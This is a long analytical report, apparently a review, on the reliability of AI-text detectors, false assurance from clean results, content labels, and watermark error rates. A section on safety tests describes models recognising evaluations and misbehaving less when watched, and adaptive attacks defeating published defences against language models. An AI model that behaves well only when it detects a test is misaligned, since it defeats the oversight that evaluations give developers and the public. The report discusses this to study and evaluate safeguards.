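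In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), the Nassau County Supreme Court judge ruled for Newby on 28 January. Newsday reported that she called Adelphi's finding and its denial of his appeal "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record.

The decision is narrower than those words suggest. New York's "Supreme Court" is a trial court, so other judges need not follow its ruling. LCW attributes the outcome to the lack of a fair process. Newby had argued that Adelphi denied him the hearing and the adviser promised in its code of conduct. A university that followed its code might still win a similar case with the same detector score as evidence.

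A university would have a better chance of defending a misconduct finding with evidence that someone can check. *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* (Ali, 2026) reports that a Dubai court in 2026 upheld a university's dismissal of a master's student over an AI-written thesis, on grounds that included fabricated references. A student accused of inventing a reference can disprove the accusation by producing the article.

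Most disputes never reach a court. For example, a senior at the University of Houston-Downtown appealed an F for supposedly AI-generated work and had it overturned (Wallace, 2026, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*).

### Accuracy from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors had an average false positive rate of 61% on essays by non-native writers of English, the figure that critics of detectors still quote most often. They tested GPTZero, Originality.ai, Sapling, Crossplag, ZeroGPT, Quill.org's detector and OpenAI's 2023 classifier. They did not test Turnitin's detector, although Vanderbilt cited coverage of the study when it dropped that detector.

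The essays came from people preparing for TOEFL, an English-language test. The same tools were far more accurate on essays by American pupils writing in their first language. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) explains that many detectors measured how predictable a text was, and that people writing carefully in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words and sentence patterns.

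More recent detectors have done much better. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the 2025 audit from the University of Chicago, Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, had four AI models write matching versions, and ran everything through several detectors. One of them, Pangram, wrongly flagged none of the long human-written passages, which were novel excerpts and résumés averaging roughly 800 to 1,000 words. Its highest false-positive rate was 0.75%, on short restaurant reviews.

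That test favoured the detectors because, for each detector and type of text, the researchers chose the cut-off score that best separated human from AI writing in the same passages they were testing. The collection also contained no student essays.

Other evidence partly fills that gap. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* describes a professor's test of Pangram on 278 reading responses that his students had written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram rated all of them human-written, though its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* used GPTZero, one of the seven tools from 2023, and found no sign that it wrongly flagged more essays by applicants who had taken an English test.

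*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 human-written abstracts, the largest recent sample. Pangram wrongly flagged one, a rate of 0.02%, and the true rate is probably no higher than 0.11%. If the 0.02% rate held for student work, Washington State would see about 30 wrong flags a term at its volume, instead of almost 1,500. The tradeoff is that Pangram missed between 27% and 45% of abstracts that AI had rewritten, depending on the field.

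Flags have also become more trustworthy because more students use AI. In spring 2023, Turnitin reported that 3.5% of submissions contained at least 80% AI text. If it wrongly flagged at most 1% of all papers, up to 29% of those flags could have been mistakes. *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (InDaily, 2026) reported that Turnitin's figure for Australia was 10% from October 2025 to April 2026. With the same 1% limit, at most a tenth of those flags could be mistakes. InDaily's wording could also mean 10% of the submissions that used any AI, in which case up to about 19% of the flags could be mistakes.

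### What a better detector still cannot settle

Universities usually want to know whether a student broke a rule. Even an accurate flag can't establish that, because it shows only that AI was probably used on the text, and many courses permit some help with editing.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues tested how detectors handle different amounts of AI help. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–2015 and half from 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then produced three new versions of each. For one, it improved the abstract's prose. For another, it did the same with the full article as context, and for the third, it wrote a new abstract from the article alone. The researchers then ran every version through a humanizer, Undetectable AI. The table shows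 the share that each detector flagged.

| Version of the abstract | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| AI improved the author's abstract | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| AI wrote a new abstract from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All three AI versions, after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% |

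The first row probably shows the detectors working. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 originals from before ChatGPT, so most flags on the recent originals are likely to reflect real AI use. Karr and colleagues are more cautious, since nobody knows whether those authors used AI. The rates also varied widely by field, with Pangram flagging 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of recent theology abstracts. Differences in style alone can hardly explain that gap, because Pangram flagged none of the theology abstracts from 2013.

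The next two rows matter more to a student who admits using AI but says it only polished her writing. For the older abstracts, Pangram was about 1.5 times (97.4 / 64.4) as likely to flag one that AI had written from scratch as one that AI had improved. For the recent abstracts, the ratio was 1.2. If a panel thinks it equally likely that AI wrote her essay or polished it, a Pangram flag should raise the chance that AI wrote it from 50% to 60% at most. Pangram is one of the most accurate detectors available, but its flag is weaker evidence on this question than a flag from OpenAI's 2023 classifier was on whether AI had written a text at all.

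GPTZero separated the two somewhat better, with ratios of 2.2 and 1.8, because it missed more of the improved abstracts.

Karr and colleagues conclude that detectors punish acceptable editing and miss evasion. The evidence that they miss evasion is strong, at least for the humanizer tested here, although Pangram had performed well against a different one in the Chicago audit. Whether they punish acceptable editing depends on what counts as acceptable. The researchers told Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar, and many courses would forbid it. They also studied abstracts by published academics and did not observe any punishments.

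Pangram now has a middle label for text that is "AI-assisted, but not fully AI-generated". If accurate, the label would help a panel, but it could not show whether a student broke the rules. The MIT committee found that rules on AI vary widely between instructors, so the same edit may be allowed in one course and forbidden in another. A panel would have to check the syllabus to find out which rule applied.

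A better detector also does not help an accused student answer the charge. Anyone can compare the two passages in a plagiarism match, but an AI score comes with nothing to compare, as Colorado State University's *Why you can't find Turnitin's AI Writing Detection tool* pointed out. The paramedic student at ACU had only an essay with blue highlighting, and Newby could offer only the scores of other detectors.

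A more accurate detector makes it harder for the few honest students it flags to defend themselves. Suppose 12% of 100,000 essays contain AI-generated text, and a detector catches 60% of them with a false positive rate of 0.02%. It would correctly flag 7,200 essays and wrongly flag about 18. A panel that knew these figures would be right to think that nearly every flagged student who denied using AI was lying. In 2023 an innocent student could point to the detector's error rate. The 18 students wrongly flagged here would need drafts or a version history, and someone who wrote her essay in one sitting might have neither.

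### The case for keeping detectors

When Washington State cancelled its contract, some faculty objected. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the faculty senate's forum, complained that the decision came mid-semester without warning. It also described substantial unauthorised AI use across the campus and said instructors lacked support in dealing with it, especially in online and writing-heavy courses.

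These instructors have a point, because undetected cheating harms honest students. A student who writes her own essay competes with AI-written ones for grades, scholarships and places on graduate courses, and her degree loses value if employers stop trusting it. The problem is also growing. A survey that Do cites found that 12% of British undergraduates put AI-generated text straight into assessed work in 2026, up from 3% in 2024.

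Instructors still suspect students after a detector is switched off, and their own guesses are poor. In the admissions study, staff rated how likely it was that AI had written each essay. They scored 0.70 on the scale where guessing gets 0.5, close to the 0.66 that OpenAI's 2023 classifier scored on its own test. Of the essays that staff suspected, GPTZero classified about a third as human-written. Both staff figures take GPTZero's labels as correct, so their exact values are uncertain, but GPTZero flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, which suggests that it rarely flags human writing.

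Staff also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for writing quality. The admissions office used no detector and had no procedure for enforcing its ban on AI, yet each AI-written essay appeared to lower an applicant's chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points. An honest applicant whose prose sounded like AI could lose marks in the same way, and she could not appeal a suspicion she never heard about, whereas a detector's flag at least leaves a record she could challenge.

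Davis's memo makes a similar comparison, citing research in which even people skilled at spotting AI text wrongly flagged 4% or more of human writing, a higher rate than Turnitin claims. Davis rightly concluded that suspicion is not enough to find a student responsible. But the comparison also means an instructor deciding whose drafts to examine would do better with a good detector than with instinct.

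As alternatives, the MIT committee recommends oral examinations, portfolios and conversations about work done outside class. These are expensive, and the committee acknowledges that they need more teaching assistants and perhaps smaller classes. Goldbach (2026) objects in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that oral examinations also favour students who think quickly and speak comfortably. He prefers to assess the drafting process, and his company sells software for that.

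The strongest case for detectors is therefore that a university could keep an accurate one and use it only to decide which students to talk to. ACU and Washington State intended something close to this, but it failed because instructors could still start a misconduct case with only a score. A university could prevent this by having its misconduct office reject any referral without a second kind of evidence, such as an invented reference or a version history in which 2,000 words appear at once. The office would check for this evidence before notifying the student, so that a score alone could not leave her waiting for six months.

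## When a clean result gives false assurance

Universities gave up AI detectors largely because the software wrongly flagged some students. Missed AI-written essays draw fewer complaints, because the student doesn't appeal and the teacher who trusted the clean result never learns that it was wrong.

A clean result gives false assurance when it makes people more confident that something is safe or genuine than the result justifies. This can happen in three ways. The tool may miss cases it should catch. It may cover only some sources, so that anything from elsewhere passes automatically. Or people may drop their other checks because they have the tool, which can leave them worse off even if the tool works as its developer claims.

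### Aldrich Ames and the Epic sepsis model

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, and the Soviets executed at least ten of the agents he betrayed. He passed CIA polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. By the second test, he had paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and a colleague had reported that he was living beyond his salary. The examiners apparently did not know about these suspicions. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, nearly three years after he passed the second test.

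Suppose Ames's spending had led investigators to put the chance that he was a spy at 10%. With the error rates in the National Research Council's example, passing the polygraph should have lowered that to 8.2% if the examiner used the high threshold, or 2.6% with the low one. Even 2.6% is 26 times the chance that an ordinary employee in that example is a spy, so a pass was no reason to stop asking where his money came from. The CIA did keep looking for the leak, and the hunt was slow for other reasons too, so nobody can say how much the polygraph delayed it. The council warned in 2003 that overconfidence in the test could lead agencies to relax their other security measures.

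Hospitals have a similar problem with software meant to warn them of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells medical records systems, supplied a sepsis model to hundreds of American hospitals. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it on 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Its area under the curve was 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

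When the sepsis model gave no alert, the patient did not have sepsis about 95% of the time, but a model that never gave an alert would have been right about 93% of the time. A clean result lowered the chance of sepsis only from 6.6% to 5.4%. Its likelihood ratio was about 0.81, the same as for a clean result from OpenAI's 2023 classifier.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. In 2022 it revised the model, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data first. The new version also relied less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. A model that relies on signs of a doctor's suspicion is not an independent check on the doctor. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the original model's area under the curve was 0.87 over the whole hospital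 stay but only 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, so the absence of an alert was least informative for patients whom nobody yet suspected of having it.

Wong and colleagues counted the missed cases but did not measure whether staff watched patients less closely when the alarm was silent, so their study shows how unreliable a clean result was but not how much harm it did.

### What an unmarked file may be

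The sepsis model was meant to assess every patient, but tools that look for a company's watermark or signed record provide no information about most of the world's files. OpenAI's verifier therefore draws no conclusion when it finds no signal. An unmarked picture may come from a camera, another company's model, or an OpenAI product if someone has removed the mark. OpenAI advises users to check the original file where they can and to have a person review any high-stakes automated decision.

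Running more of these tools does not necessarily help. According to the EBU, Meta's detector looks for Meta's own watermark, and TikTok's looks for content made with the tools of its parent company, ByteDance. If a forger made a photograph with a freely downloadable model that adds no watermark, the OpenAI, Meta and TikTok detectors would all return clean results every time. An editor may feel three times as sure that the photograph is real after seeing those results, but their combined likelihood ratio against that forger is 1, so they provide no evidence.

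Some people also use a tool on content it doesn't cover. OpenAI's checker doesn't accept video, so researchers and journalists have been uploading screenshots from videos. A clean result on a screenshot is close to meaningless, though a detected signal might still be informative.

### Headlines without a warning

Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake with warnings on false news. If only some false headlines carry a warning, readers may take a missing warning as a sign that a headline is true. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this on 5,271 Americans recruited online. Each participant rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Half saw no warnings, and the other half saw six of the false headlines tagged "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers".

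On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187, but the average for false headlines without the tag rose to 0.229. The increase was small, roughly a third the size of the tag's direct effect. Of the participants asked what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

The effect was larger in a second experiment, in which 1,568 people who shared political content online said whether they would consider sharing each headline. This time three-quarters of the false headlines had "FALSE" stamped across the picture in red.

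| Headline | Would share, no stamps shown | Would share, some false headlines stamped |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | 29.8% | 16.1% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True | 40.9% | 44.5% |

It would be unfair to call these readers foolish. Pennycook and colleagues showed mathematically that a perfectly rational reader should also trust unmarked headlines more. If p is the chance that a headline is true and c is the share of false headlines that get a warning, then, ignoring fact-checkers' mistakes,

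chance that an unmarked headline is true = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

In the first experiment, half of the headlines were true and half of the false ones had a tag, so an untagged headline had a 67% chance of being true. If fact-checkers had tagged only 2% of the false headlines, that chance would have been 50.5%, and a missing tag would have been almost no evidence that a headline was true. Readers therefore need to know what share of false headlines get tagged, and someone scrolling through social media can't find that out.

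The same figures indicate how much coverage a warning system needs to do more good than harm. In the second experiment, stamps would reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if they covered more than about 32% of those headlines. For the accuracy ratings in the first experiment, the break-even point is about 21%. Both calculations assume that people would trust unmarked headlines just as much if fewer warnings appeared. The formula suggests that people should trust unmarked headlines less in that case, so the real break-even points are probably lower.

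Pennycook and colleagues also found a remedy, which was to stamp "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines. Participants could then see that an unmarked headline was unchecked, and were slightly less willing to share it than people who saw no stamps. The developer of an AI detector can't add a similar stamp to human writing, because that would require a reliable way to show that a person wrote it.

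### AI labels and the pictures left unlabelled

Social media platforms have promised to label AI-generated pictures but do so inconsistently. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes an audit in which a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. That is below both break-even points for news warnings, although labels on pictures may work differently.

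The evidence that AI labels mislead people about unlabelled pictures is mixed. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, six of which had AI-generated or altered images. In two of the three groups, three of those six posts carried a label. Labels made an AI image seem less authentic by about 0.27 standard deviations and made unlabelled images seem more authentic by 0.057 standard deviations.

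However, that second figure combines real photographs with unlabelled AI images. People are right to trust real photographs more, and the increase in trust was statistically significant only for those. For unlabelled AI images, the increase was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The study was too small to show whether the two increases differed.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two much larger experiments, with 11,044 people in all, which also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works*, however, found almost no overall change in how people judged unlabelled synthetic images. It attributes this to labels implying that unlabelled images were genuine while also making people more suspicious of images in general, so that the two effects cancelled out. Whether a platform's users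 end up too trusting may depend on which effect is stronger there.

A picture that correctly carries no AI label can mislead people too. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. When the AI images were labelled, people were better at rejecting false claims beside them. But they were also more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images and to doubt true claims beside AI images.

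The label indicated who made the picture, but participants used it to judge whether the story was true. Overall, their ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where 0 is guessing. The difference was barely statistically significant. About three-quarters of those who had seen the labels said they would like them on real platforms.

### Evolv, Workado and what the seller disclosed

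Nobody hid the gaps in the labelling in these experiments. But the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against two companies whose advertising left out weaknesses in the tools they sold.

Evolv makes scanners that use electromagnetic fields and AI to find weapons on people as they walk through. By November 2024 its scanners were in more than 800 American schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely advertised the scanners as detecting all weapons and ignoring harmless belongings. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

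Evolv had seen test results that should have warned its customers about its weapons scanners. It publicised a 25-page report on a 2021 stadium trial as independent validation. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes a 52-page version that Evolv did not release, in which the scanner detected only 58% of knives. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the FTC's allegation that Evolv helped design the trial and worked with the testers to remove negative findings from the report. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. It disputed the allegations and said the FTC had objected to its past marketing, not to the scanners' core effectiveness.

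Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC announced that the detector's accuracy on general text was actually 53%. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, shows that 53% was the share of non-academic AI text the detector caught. Its best overall accuracy on a mixture of human and AI non-academic text was 74.5%.

The detection rate matters most to anyone who relies on a clean result. Suppose half of the texts that people check are AI-written. Even if the detector never flagged a human text, 32% of the texts it cleared would be AI-written. A customer who believed the advertisement would expect about 2%.

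OpenAI's 2023 classifier missed an even larger share of AI text, 74%, but OpenAI published the figure, so teachers could work out that a clean result meant little, whether or not many did. A school that bought Evolv's scanners before autumn 2022 couldn't have known that they missed 42% of knives in the stadium trial. If it had known, it might have kept searching bags. According to NBC Chicago, the technology firm IPVM made the longer report public that autumn, after receiving it by mistake through a public records request. Later buyers could have found the figure there, but Evolv had not published it. Hiding a known weakness can mislead even careful users, though disclosing it doesn't guarantee that users will be careful.

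Workado's case is less clear-cut. Students in Norway had built the model underlying its detector for an undergraduate thesis, training it on abstracts of research papers. The thesis reported good results on abstracts and poor results on other text. Workado advertised the good result without testing the detector on the marketing copy its customers wrote. The FTC did not allege that Workado knew how badly the detector performed. A rule that developers must disclose only the weaknesses they know of rewards sellers for not testing their products.

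The settlement partly closes that gap. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado may make claims about a detector's effectiveness only if it has reliable evidence when it makes them, and it must describe that evidence on its web pages. But Workado can also comply by making no claims, which would spare its customers a false figure without telling them how effective the detector is.

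### Safety tests for AI models

AI developers test their models before release, and people can read too much into a good result. Suppose a chatbot refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test. After n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.3%, or up to about 3,000 harmful answers if users send a million such requests.

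Even that limit holds only if real requests resemble the ones in the test, and attackers choose theirs to get through. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, re-examined 12 published defences against attacks on language models. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original results were accurate for the attacks tested, but those attacks were fairly weak.

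Filters have the same limitation. In the earlier example of a filter that catches 90% of harmful requests, only about one in 9,800 of the requests it lets through is harmful. A clean result is therefore excellent evidence that an ordinary user's request is harmless, but it is no evidence of that when an attacker has downloaded the filter and tried wordings until one passed.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that special training had cut the rate of covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. They cautioned that the trained model recognised more often that it was being tested, and found evidence that this recognition itself reduced misbehaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside the test.

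A clean result can be much less reassuring if the model sometimes recognises that it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a test would reveal the tendency 60% of the time if the model could not recognise tests. A pass would then lower the chance to 4.3%. If the model recognises half of such tests and behaves well in them, the test reveals the tendency only 30% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to 7.2%.

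Developers sometimes treat weak results as conclusive. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed their reports on dangerous capabilities. He argued that the companies often concluded that a model was safe without explaining why the test results supported this, and that some had not tried hard enough to bring out what the model could do. This is one critic's reading, but anyone can check it against the published reports.

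Some developers and evaluators have been more cautious. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought it would learn little from the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

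Evidence about the companies and governments that buy AI models is much scarcer, but Evolv's customers may offer a hint. In *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman quote a school safety director who wanted more scanners because he had confiscated several firearms on his first day with Evolv. Those confiscations are a good reason to value the scanners, but he could not count the weapons they missed. A company that installs a filter will similarly see a log of everything it blocked, but not of what it missed.

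### When a partial check beats none

The safety director could fairly reply that a scanner can miss some weapons and still catch others. A school that had no screening before has no other check to drop, so each weapon found is a gain. The same is true of a filter on a chatbot that had none, unless the operator then offers the chatbot to riskier users because it has a filter.

Where another check already exists, the answer depends on what happens to it. Suppose the old check finds a share q of the problems, the new tool finds a share s, and the old check finds only a share r once people have the tool. If the two miss things independently, the tool helps only if

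(1 − s) × (1 − r) < 1 − q

The table applies this to knives, using the 58% detection rate from the report that Evolv withheld and an invented figure of 70% for a careful bag search.

| Arrangement | Knives missed |
|---|---|
| Careful search of every bag | 30% |
| Scanner, and the same careful search of every bag | 13% |
| Scanner, and a hurried search that finds 40% | 25% |
| Scanner, and a cursory search that finds 20% | 34% |
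| Scanner alone | 42% |
| Scanner, and a careful search only of people it flags | 59% |

In this example, guards can search much less carefully before the scanner does harm, as long as they still find about 29% of knives. But Evolv advertised that schools could cut labour costs by 70% and let people keep their belongings in their bags, so dropping the old check was much of the reason to buy the scanner.

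The last row of the table is a problem for anyone who wants to use an unreliable tool fairly. If a university treats a flag only as a reason to look for better evidence, it won't look for evidence in the cases the tool misses. A school that can't search every bag could search a random sample of the people the scanner clears.

Such a sample would also show how often the tool fails. If a hospital where the sepsis model performed as reported had reviewed 500 randomly chosen stays without an alert, it could have expected to find about 27 missed cases of sepsis. It could then have told its staff how little reassurance to take from the absence of an alert, without waiting for a published study.

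## Whether public use makes the tool better

OpenAI asked for public feedback on its AI-text detector in January 2023, but it could learn only a limited amount from that feedback because people who run a text through a detector usually can't find out who wrote it. A hospital, by contrast, can count the sepsis cases its software misses, because doctors can establish who had sepsis.

Release could still improve a tool. Users can report mistakes, researchers can measure error rates independently, outsiders can contribute a better method, and the developer can see what people do with the results. Public access helps most with gathering users' reports and seeing how they use the results. Researchers can measure error rates under a restricted programme, and they have improved detectors using only a published description of the method.

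### What OpenAI reported learning

When OpenAI launched its classifier in 2023, it linked on the launch page to a feedback form for teachers, administrators, parents and students. It also said there that classifiers like this one could be "updated and retrained based on successful attacks", so reports of failures could help improve the tool. But OpenAI withdrew the classifier less than six months later.

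In a case study for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidelines on synthetic media, OpenAI (2024) explained why it released and later withdrew the classifier. It released the tool because teachers and others were asking for help, and because other detectors were circulating without a clear account of their limits. It withdrew the tool partly because of feedback about accuracy and partly because it worried that people were relying on it for serious decisions despite the stated limitations.

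The feedback about accuracy can't have told OpenAI much, since the company had published the error rates itself. The useful lesson was OpenAI's conclusion that people may not take a tool's limitations into account, which can lead to "false confidence or inaccurate conclusions". This agrees with the experiments on warnings, but OpenAI gave no figures and did not report how many people had used the classifier or filled in the form, or what decisions they had made.

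A developer could learn how teachers use a detector, with less risk to students than a public release, by trying it in 30 schools and having researchers record what teachers do after each flag. Teachers who know they are being watched may be more careful than usual, so a trial would probably understate misuse. It would still have given OpenAI figures on misuse, which the public release apparently did not.

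OpenAI published even less about its 2024 preview of an image classifier. Approved testers got a true/false verdict and a score for how likely it was that DALL·E 3 had made the image, according to Videomaker's *OpenAI trials deepfake detector for DALL-E*. OpenAI wanted them to assess how well the classifier worked and study its use in practice. OpenAI's August 2024 update included no findings from the testers. When OpenAI launched its public checker in 2026, it credited the preview but did not say what it had learned from it.

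In the case study, OpenAI had judged attached records and watermarks too easy to evade and had chosen a classifier instead. The public 2026 tool looks for both, and OpenAI does not mention a classifier in it. Testers may have found that the classifier did badly on real pictures, or watermarks may have improved. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which, so the preview is not much evidence that restricted release improves a tool either.

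### Why complaints are weak evidence of error

Some users know whether a person or a chatbot wrote a text, because they wrote it themselves or just had a chatbot write it. But someone who tests a detector on 20 of her own essays will probably report only the one it flagged. The developer then can't calculate an error rate from the reports.

Complaints from accused students are even harder to interpret, because students who used AI may complain too. The table compares the 2023 classifier with a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 0.1% of human-written ones. Both check 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written. The complaint rates are invented, at 60% for wrongly flagged students and 30% for correctly flagged students.

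| | 2023 classifier | Much better detector |
|---|---|---|
| Honest students wrongly flagged | 81 | 1 |
| Complaints from honest students | 49 | 1 |
| Complaints from students who used AI | 8 | 27 |
| AI-written essays missed | 74 | 10 |

If a better detector cut wrong flags by about 99%, complaints would fall by only about half, and nearly all the remaining complaints would dispute correct flags. A developer that retrained its detector on those complaints, treating each disputed essay as human-written, would make the detector worse. Hardly anyone would report the AI-written essays that the detector missed.

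User reports are more useful for suggesting what to test than for measuring how often a tool fails. If several lawyers complain that an AI-text detector flags their contracts, the developer can run it on 5,000 contracts signed before ChatGPT existed and count the flags. Public release has the advantage of bringing in reports from people whom a research programme would never admit.

### A test of the open version of Claude's watermark

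When Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026, many users objected that this would spoil the code Claude writes, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic told them the watermark had no practical effect on quality. Neither side could prove its case, because nobody outside Anthropic can turn the watermark off and compare the results.

But Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID for text, and Google has published SynthID's code. Nemecek and colleagues therefore added the watermark to two models that anyone can download, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model 500 open-ended questions and generated three answers to each: one with the watermark, one without it from the same random starting point, and one without it from a different starting point. Comparing the two answers without the watermark showed how much ordinary answers differ, so that the researchers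 would not attribute normal variation to the watermark. They did the same with 364 programming problems, generating ten programs per problem each way. They decided in advance how large a difference would count as a loss of quality.

The watermark made almost no measurable difference to the prose. It changed perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to a language model, by 0.3% on both models. Changing the starting point alone changed perplexity by 1.5% on Llama. An AI judge rated most pairs of answers as ties and split the rest almost evenly.

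On Gemma, 61.8% of watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of those without the watermark. On Llama, watermarking lowered the pass rate from 63.8% to 60.7%, a small but statistically significant loss. The larger problem was that the detector was barely better than guessing on code, with an area under the curve of 0.55 for Gemma and 0.57 for Llama. More than a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart.

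The users' fears about code therefore seem exaggerated, at least for this method on two fairly small models. The test doesn't show how strongly Anthropic applies the watermark, or whether it turns it off for code. Nemecek and colleagues sorted the disputed claims by the evidence needed to settle them. Anyone can check Anthropic's statement that the text contains no hidden characters, and it has held up. Other claims require matched answers from Claude with and without the watermark, which only Anthropic can release.

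The assurance that the watermark can't identify users is the hardest to check. If a company gave each customer a different key, it could trace a text by seeing which key matched, and outsiders couldn't detect this by testing the text.

Nemecek and colleagues conclude that this inability to check is a bigger failure than any flaw in watermarking. That is persuasive for error rates, which an accused writer needs to know but can't measure herself. It is less persuasive for quality, because these outside researchers found much the same thing as Google did in its own comparison of nearly 20 million live answers.

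### What a 1% false positive rate promises

Two months later, *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detector that is supposed to flag only 1% of unmarked text keeps to that error rate.

Most watermarking methods guarantee only that the false positive rate averages 1% over all the secret keys a company might draw, which statisticians call marginal validity. But a company draws one key and uses it on everything, so an accused writer needs conditional validity, which means that the rate is at most 1% for the key actually in use. Suppose 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average is 1%, but a company that drew a bad key would wrongly flag one in ten human-written texts for as long as it used that key.

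Keys score text differently because texts share phrases. If a key gives a high score to a word that often follows "the", it raises the score of almost every English text. textGrain and SynthID reduce this problem by looking at the four preceding tokens, since any particular run of four is rare. The problem still occurs in repetitive text, such as computer programs that all begin with the same licence notice.

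Dao and colleagues drew 1,000 random keys for each watermark and tested them on 11 collections of 10,000 unmarked passages each. They called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of the passages in a collection. They did not have access to OpenAI's detector, so they rebuilt it from the company's technical report.

Their version of textGrain did fairly well. Its false positive rate averaged 1% on every collection, and on most collections hardly any keys had a rate above 1.5%. On Python code, however, 4.4% of keys did. If OpenAI drew its key at random and never tested it, there is about a one in 23 chance that it wrongly flags more than 1.5% of Python programs. OpenAI may well have tested its key, but testing it on one kind of text would not have been enough, because a key's rate on one collection hardly predicted its rate on another.

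SynthID's trained detector did much worse. No formula predicts how unmarked text should score on it, so a developer has to collect such text and choose a cut-off that only 1% of it exceeds. This works if the texts people check later resemble the collected ones. Dao and colleagues set the cut-off for each key using ordinary web pages, then tried the detector on other material.

| Unmarked text | Share wrongly flagged, with a target of 1% |
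|---|---|
| Other web pages from the same source | 1.1% |
| English Wikipedia | 0.4% |
| Scientific papers | 2.0% |
| Emails from the company Enron | 10.7% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 20.4% |
| US court opinions | 20.8% |
| Python code | 34.1% |

All 1,000 keys were bad on the emails, parliamentary proceedings, court opinions and code. Even if the detector caught every watermarked program, its false positive rate of 0.341 on code would give a flag a likelihood ratio of only 2.9, the same as OpenAI's 2023 classifier.

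This weakens the argument that watermark detectors, unlike those based on style, treat all writers alike. The argument is stronger for a simpler SynthID detector that only averages the scores, because its false positive rate stayed close to 1% on every collection and few of its keys were bad. The trained detector catches more watermarked text, but its error rate depended heavily on what people had written. Dao and colleagues did not test student essays or writing by people still learning English, so the error rate for those is unknown.

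They suspect that Google uses a version of the trained detector but could not confirm it, and Google may have set its cut-off using a much wider range of texts. Anthropic's detector settings are also unknown. If either company calibrated mainly on web pages, a journalist checking a court opinion could face a false positive rate 20 times the target.

### Improvements from people without access

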